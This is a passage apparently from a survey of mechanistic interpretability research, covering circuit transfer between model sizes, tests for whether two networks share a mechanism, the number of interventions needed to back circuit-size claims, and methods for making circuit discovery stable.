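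The most direct attempt to predict the components themselves is by Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They scored how much each head and hidden layer of a small model mattered for a task, then trained a table of weights to convert these scores into scores for a larger model. To evaluate a prediction, they kept only the highest-ranked components of the larger model and measured how much of its behaviour survived, averaged over circuits of different sizes. The next table gives their results for multiple-choice questions. Its last column, calculated from the others, shows how much of the improvement of direct analysis over a random ranking the transferred circuit achieved:

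| Small and large model | Random | Transferred | Direct analysis | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

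Shao and colleagues report higher recovery rates, such as 28 to 33 per cent for Qwen-2.5, because they do not subtract the rate that a random ranking would achieve. The one complete success was also easier to achieve than it looks, because direct analysis of the 3B Llama model worked poorly.

The small model's scores did contain useful information. Shuffling them among the small model's components lowered the result for the 3B Llama model from 0.48 to 0.27. The table of weights could also work on a task it had not been trained on. But matching layers by relative depth alone did no better than chance, and training the table requires many runs of the larger model. The method can therefore reduce the work of analysing a larger model, but it cannot predict a circuit from the small model alone.

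Predictions may also fail suddenly as models grow. In Qwen2.5, Venkatesh found the most important head for indirect objects in the last of 24 layers at 0.5 billion parameters, but in the first layer at 1.5 and 7 billion. A prediction based on the smallest model would have put the head at the wrong end of the larger ones. Few researchers have searched for circuits in models above about 8 billion parameters. According to Venkatesh, one study of Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, found that the standard techniques still worked but only partly explained what the components meant.

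## How to tell whether two networks use the same mechanism (2025–2026)

Counting the mechanisms in a set of networks requires a rule for when two mechanisms are the same. A rule that compares only frequencies, for example, can count a Clock and a Pizza as one mechanism. In 2025 and 2026, several teams studied possible rules and asked what evidence could show that two networks satisfy a given rule.

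### Five kinds of sameness

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For two bits x and y, the parity is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two small networks can compute it with two hidden neurons each, where R again sets negative totals to zero:

- Network A: R(x + y) − 2R(x + y − 1)
- Network B: R(x − y) + R(y − x)

| x, y | Neurons of A | Output of A | Neurons of B | Output of B |
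|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output on all four inputs, but not on others. For example, if x and y are both 0.5, A gives 1 and B gives 0. If a component is a neuron and its connections, the networks also have the same components, because both hidden neurons in each network receive both bits and connect to the output.

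Networks A and B use different features. In A, the first neuron counts the ones and the second detects that both bits are on. In B, one neuron detects "only x" and the other detects "only y". The hidden layers therefore discard different information. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same hidden activations in A, as do (0, 0) and (1, 1) in B.

A and B also differ in causal structure, meaning how the output responds when someone changes an internal value. Replacing the activation of A's first neuron with its value on input (0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). In B, doing the same to either neuron changes the output on only one of those two inputs.

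Finally, whether the networks use the same abstract algorithm depends on the level of description. A computes "at least one, but not both", and B computes "only x, or only y", which are different algorithms. But both can also be described as comparing two bits, which makes their algorithm the same. The same problem arose in attempts to unite the solutions for modular addition.

Two networks can differ in one respect and still match in the others. For example, splitting the first neuron of A into two identical neurons, each half as strong, changes the components but not the features or the algorithm.

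### Thousands of explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a given network passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the parity of two slightly noisy bits. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations in two ways.

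One way is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed parity perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values always matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

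The first neuron in Network A takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it can be read in more than one way. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the OR reading works in A, because the second neuron is already an AND gate and the output depends on both neurons. But splitting the first neuron into two half-strength copies raises the number of readings from one to three without changing the computation. Both copies can be read as OR, or either one can be read as AND if the other is read as OR.

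The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues took the algorithms of A and B as candidates and searched for neurons that could represent each gate. To test a match, they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the two outputs still agreed. In all, 159 matches passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so by this causal test the same trained network implements both algorithms.

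As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

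These numbers partly reflect how easy the task is. Two bits have only four combinations, so few inputs can expose a wrong explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Running a circuit on its own is also a weak test, because it shows that the circuit can do the task but not that the whole network relies on it. Still, the problem also occurs in nontrivial tasks, since researchers have explained the same permutation networks both by matrices and by cosets.

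Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. A pragmatic researcher can accept any explanation that predicts what the network does and lets people control it, as long as the purpose is stated. A researcher who insists on a single explanation needs stricter tests. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything left out, or combining several kinds of test. They also concede that a unique explanation may be impossible. In classical mechanics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

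The pragmatic response works well for controlling one network but does not help count mechanisms. If every network has thousands of acceptable explanations, two researchers could explain identical networks differently, or give the same explanation for networks that have little else in common.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing one explanation per network. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. For example, "at least one, but not both" is equivalent to "not neither, and not both", but not to "only x, or only y". Network B implements "only x, or only y" but not "at least one, but not both", because its hidden layer cannot distinguish two ones from two zeros and so cannot contain an OR gate.

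Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. Their procedure, called Congruity, compares two networks without requiring an explanation of either:

1. Find the parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Alter those parts to produce variants, which should still have the same interpretation as the original.
3. Check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear formula can convert each into the other with little error.
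4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

Let p be the share of comparisons in which the first network is closer to its own variant than to the other's, and let q be the same share for the second network. The score is 1 − |p + q − 1|. If the networks share an interpretation, each comparison is like a coin toss, so p and q are about 0.5 and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, p and q are both 1 and the score is 0.

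A weakness of the formula is that the score is also 1 when p is 1 and q is 0, even though every comparison had a clear outcome. This could happen when one network's variants are tightly clustered and the other's are widely scattered, so p and q are worth reporting separately.

#### Networks with known algorithms

To test the procedure, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it in different ways, such as by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting, for example by replacing each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list.

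Researchers translated each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants to preserve its internal steps. The variants had two to six layers and differed greatly in width, and all were at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one duplicate-finding network averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, but anyone counting mechanisms still has to decide whether two ways of checking a sorted list are one mechanism or two.

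Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of identifying an indirect object. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit analyses had likewise found somewhat different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make activations more alike within a family regardless of the algorithm. A better test would compare models from one family that are known to use different algorithms, as the permutation networks did.

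Sun and Toneva also prove that equivalence is meaningless unless the level of description is fixed in advance. If networks A and B are placed side by side and their outputs averaged, the combined network computes parity and contains both algorithms, so both are valid accounts of it. The same construction works for any two networks with the same outputs, and a description with a single step from input to output also fits both. So if any level of description is allowed, two networks count as using the same mechanism whenever their outputs match.

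In Congruity, the level depends on which alterations the researcher makes in step 2. The researcher therefore still chooses the level, but the method makes that choice explicit enough for someone else to repeat.

### What a finite number of experiments can show

Even with a fixed rule, researchers can test a network only so many times. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many tests a claim about a mechanism requires. (They are a different team from the He and colleagues who proved theorems about groups and modular addition.)

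Testing outputs may never be enough to tell whether two networks use the same mechanism. A recurrent network of four noisy parity units and a chain of units without feedback can be built so that their outputs have exactly the same probabilities two steps after any input, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can tell them apart. If researchers also record one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough to distinguish the two with odds of 20 to 1.

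#### Measuring the size of a circuit

For trained networks, He and colleagues use interchange interventions. They run a network on a base input and a different donor input, then copy some components' activations from the donor run into the base run. The intervention succeeds if the output then follows the donor. The minimal circuit size is the smallest number of components for which the intervention succeeds more than a chosen share of the time, such as 90 per cent.

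The researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report the parity of the bits read so far. After a network had read the first three bits of a "base" sequence, they replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a run on a "donor" sequence, then let the network read the last three bits, which were the same in both sequences. Suppose the base is 110010, which has odd parity, and the donor is 100010, which has even parity. If the copied units carry the parity, the network answers "even". There are 512 combinations of base opening, donor opening and shared ending, so the researchers could calculate every success rate exactly.

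All 30 networks were 100 per cent accurate. At the 90 per cent threshold, ten needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

He and colleagues ran the same test on language models, using the indirect-object task. They took GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in seed, and copied attention heads between prompts that called for different names. All six models were about 99 per cent accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, and no pair among its 144 heads was enough. The other five models each needed two heads, and only one pair worked in each model.

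This is consistent with the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Those heads preserve the behaviour when all the others are ablated, whereas three heads are enough to redirect the answer while the rest of the model keeps working. The difference between three heads and two is not evidence of a seed effect, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately from the other five models. Those five differed only in seed and all had the same circuit size at the 90 per cent threshold, but at 95 per cent some needed two heads and others three.

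Circuit size can therefore depend on small differences around the threshold. In one of the language models, the size at the 95 per cent threshold rose from two heads to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. If the success rate of a set of heads falls from 95.1 to 94.9 per cent, the count changes, although the mechanism may hardly have changed. Networks of equal size can also use different mechanisms, as networks A and B do with two hidden neurons each.

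#### The cost of a close call

He and colleagues require that the probability of making a wrong claim be at most α, whatever the true mechanism. The number of trials needed depends on the information distance D, which measures how much evidence per trial the best available experiment gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. If D is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. Otherwise, establishing it takes at least ln(1/α)/D trials on average.

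Take the claim that some set of two heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. Here D depends on how far the best pair is above the threshold. With α = 0.05, the formula gives these minimum costs:

| Success rate of the best pair | Interventions needed |
|---|---|
| 94% | about 290 |
| 92% | about 1,260 |
| 91% | about 5,200 |
| 90.1% | about 540,000 |

The amount of testing a claim needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires about four times as much testing. The team's procedure needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum. When researchers simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they accepted 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16 per cent.

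To show that one network needs two heads and another needs three, researchers have to find one pair that is enough in the first network and rule out every pair in the second. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in the larger models that He and colleagues tested.

Those models had between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. The researchers registered 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, with a predicted cost for each. They established 220 of the claims, and 89 per cent of the costs fell within the predicted range. Three models of one family recalled capital cities with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, and those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed exactly three. These results show that claims about circuit size can be tested rigorously in models of practical size. They do not show what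 the heads compute, or whether the three models use different algorithms.

### Two studies of circuits that differ

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether different circuits indicate different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares variants of the same task and treats circuits that fail on each other's variants as evidence of different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) conclude that very different circuits can express the same mechanism.

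The first study tested 136 pairs of task variants. A circuit failed to transfer if it reproduced the model's behaviour on the other variant clearly worse than that variant's own circuit did. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in seven. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks what a particular box contains. A circuit for questions about the first object recovered 93 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27 per cent on questions about the eighth.

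Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied only how common the words were. Five Pythia models had to continue a repeated sequence of words, the task that induction heads perform. For each model, they searched for circuits using words from four frequency bands and a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, with new examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits differed greatly, but mostly because the search is unstable. In the largest model, circuits for the same band shared on average 38.5 per cent of their combined connections, compared with 36.6 per cent for different bands. Yet circuits from repeated searches performed almost identically on each other's test data.

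Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences between bands mattered by starting with the connections shared by all five circuits and adding those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original one. Connections that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones.

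The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the network. The circuits for the two rules overlapped much less, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

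The two studies evaluate circuits differently:

| | *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Sentence structure, complexity, position or subject matter | Word frequency |
| Size of circuit | Fixed at 5% of connections | Set by how much each removal changes the output |
| Main test of transfer | The whole circuit on another variant | Connections specific to one band, added to a common core |
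| Measure | Lead of the right answer over a wrong one | Share of answers that are right |

These choices can affect the conclusion. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found with rarer words were 92 per cent accurate on prompts with more common words, but circuits found with more common words were only 72 per cent accurate on prompts with rarer ones. Under the first study's rule, this might well have counted as transfer in one direction only. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others.

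Many of the 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred may still share a mechanism, because a circuit limited to 5 per cent of the connections may leave out some that only a harder variant needs. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms.

The studies agree that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they share a mechanism. In the first, median overlap was 55 per cent for pairs that transferred one way, 54 per cent for pairs that transferred both ways and 45 per cent for pairs that transferred neither way. Successful transfer can mislead too. When the researchers searched for a single circuit using a mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes, it recovered 92 per cent of a Llama model's behaviour on addition and 70 per cent on the box questions. The circuit found for addition alone was useless for the box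 questions. Most of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or other of the circuits found separately for each task, so it probably contained two mechanisms.

Researchers who compare only lists of heads may also credit a circuit with accuracy that depends on other connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections in the common core, its accuracy was between 12 and 62 per cent, depending on the model. When they kept every outgoing connection of the selected components, it was between 51 and 99 per cent.

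### Making circuit discovery more stable

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating each search at least three times and keeping the connections that most searches find. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this kind of vote into a guarantee. They randomly delete examples from the dataset, search for a circuit using the rest, and repeat this many times. Their method includes a component in the circuit if the share of searches that select it exceeds a threshold τ, excludes it if the share that reject it exceeds τ, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

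If each example has a probability p of being deleted, the decisions hold with high confidence for any r changes to the dataset, where r is ln(1.5 − τ)/ln p, rounded down. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, ln 0.55/ln 0.9 ≈ 5.7, so r is 5, and someone could add, remove or replace any five examples without changing the decisions.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to image classifiers and GPT-2 small. In a circuit for recognising crocodiles, it kept a neuron that responded to teeth and left undecided whether to keep one that responded to birds. Its image circuits had fewer neurons than ordinary circuits and were up to 56 per cent more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. In GPT-2 small, its circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections and performed at least as well as ordinary ones.

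This makes it less likely that two circuits differ only because of a few examples. But the guarantee applies to one network and one search method. A stable circuit can still have several interpretations, as in the parity network of Méloux and colleagues.
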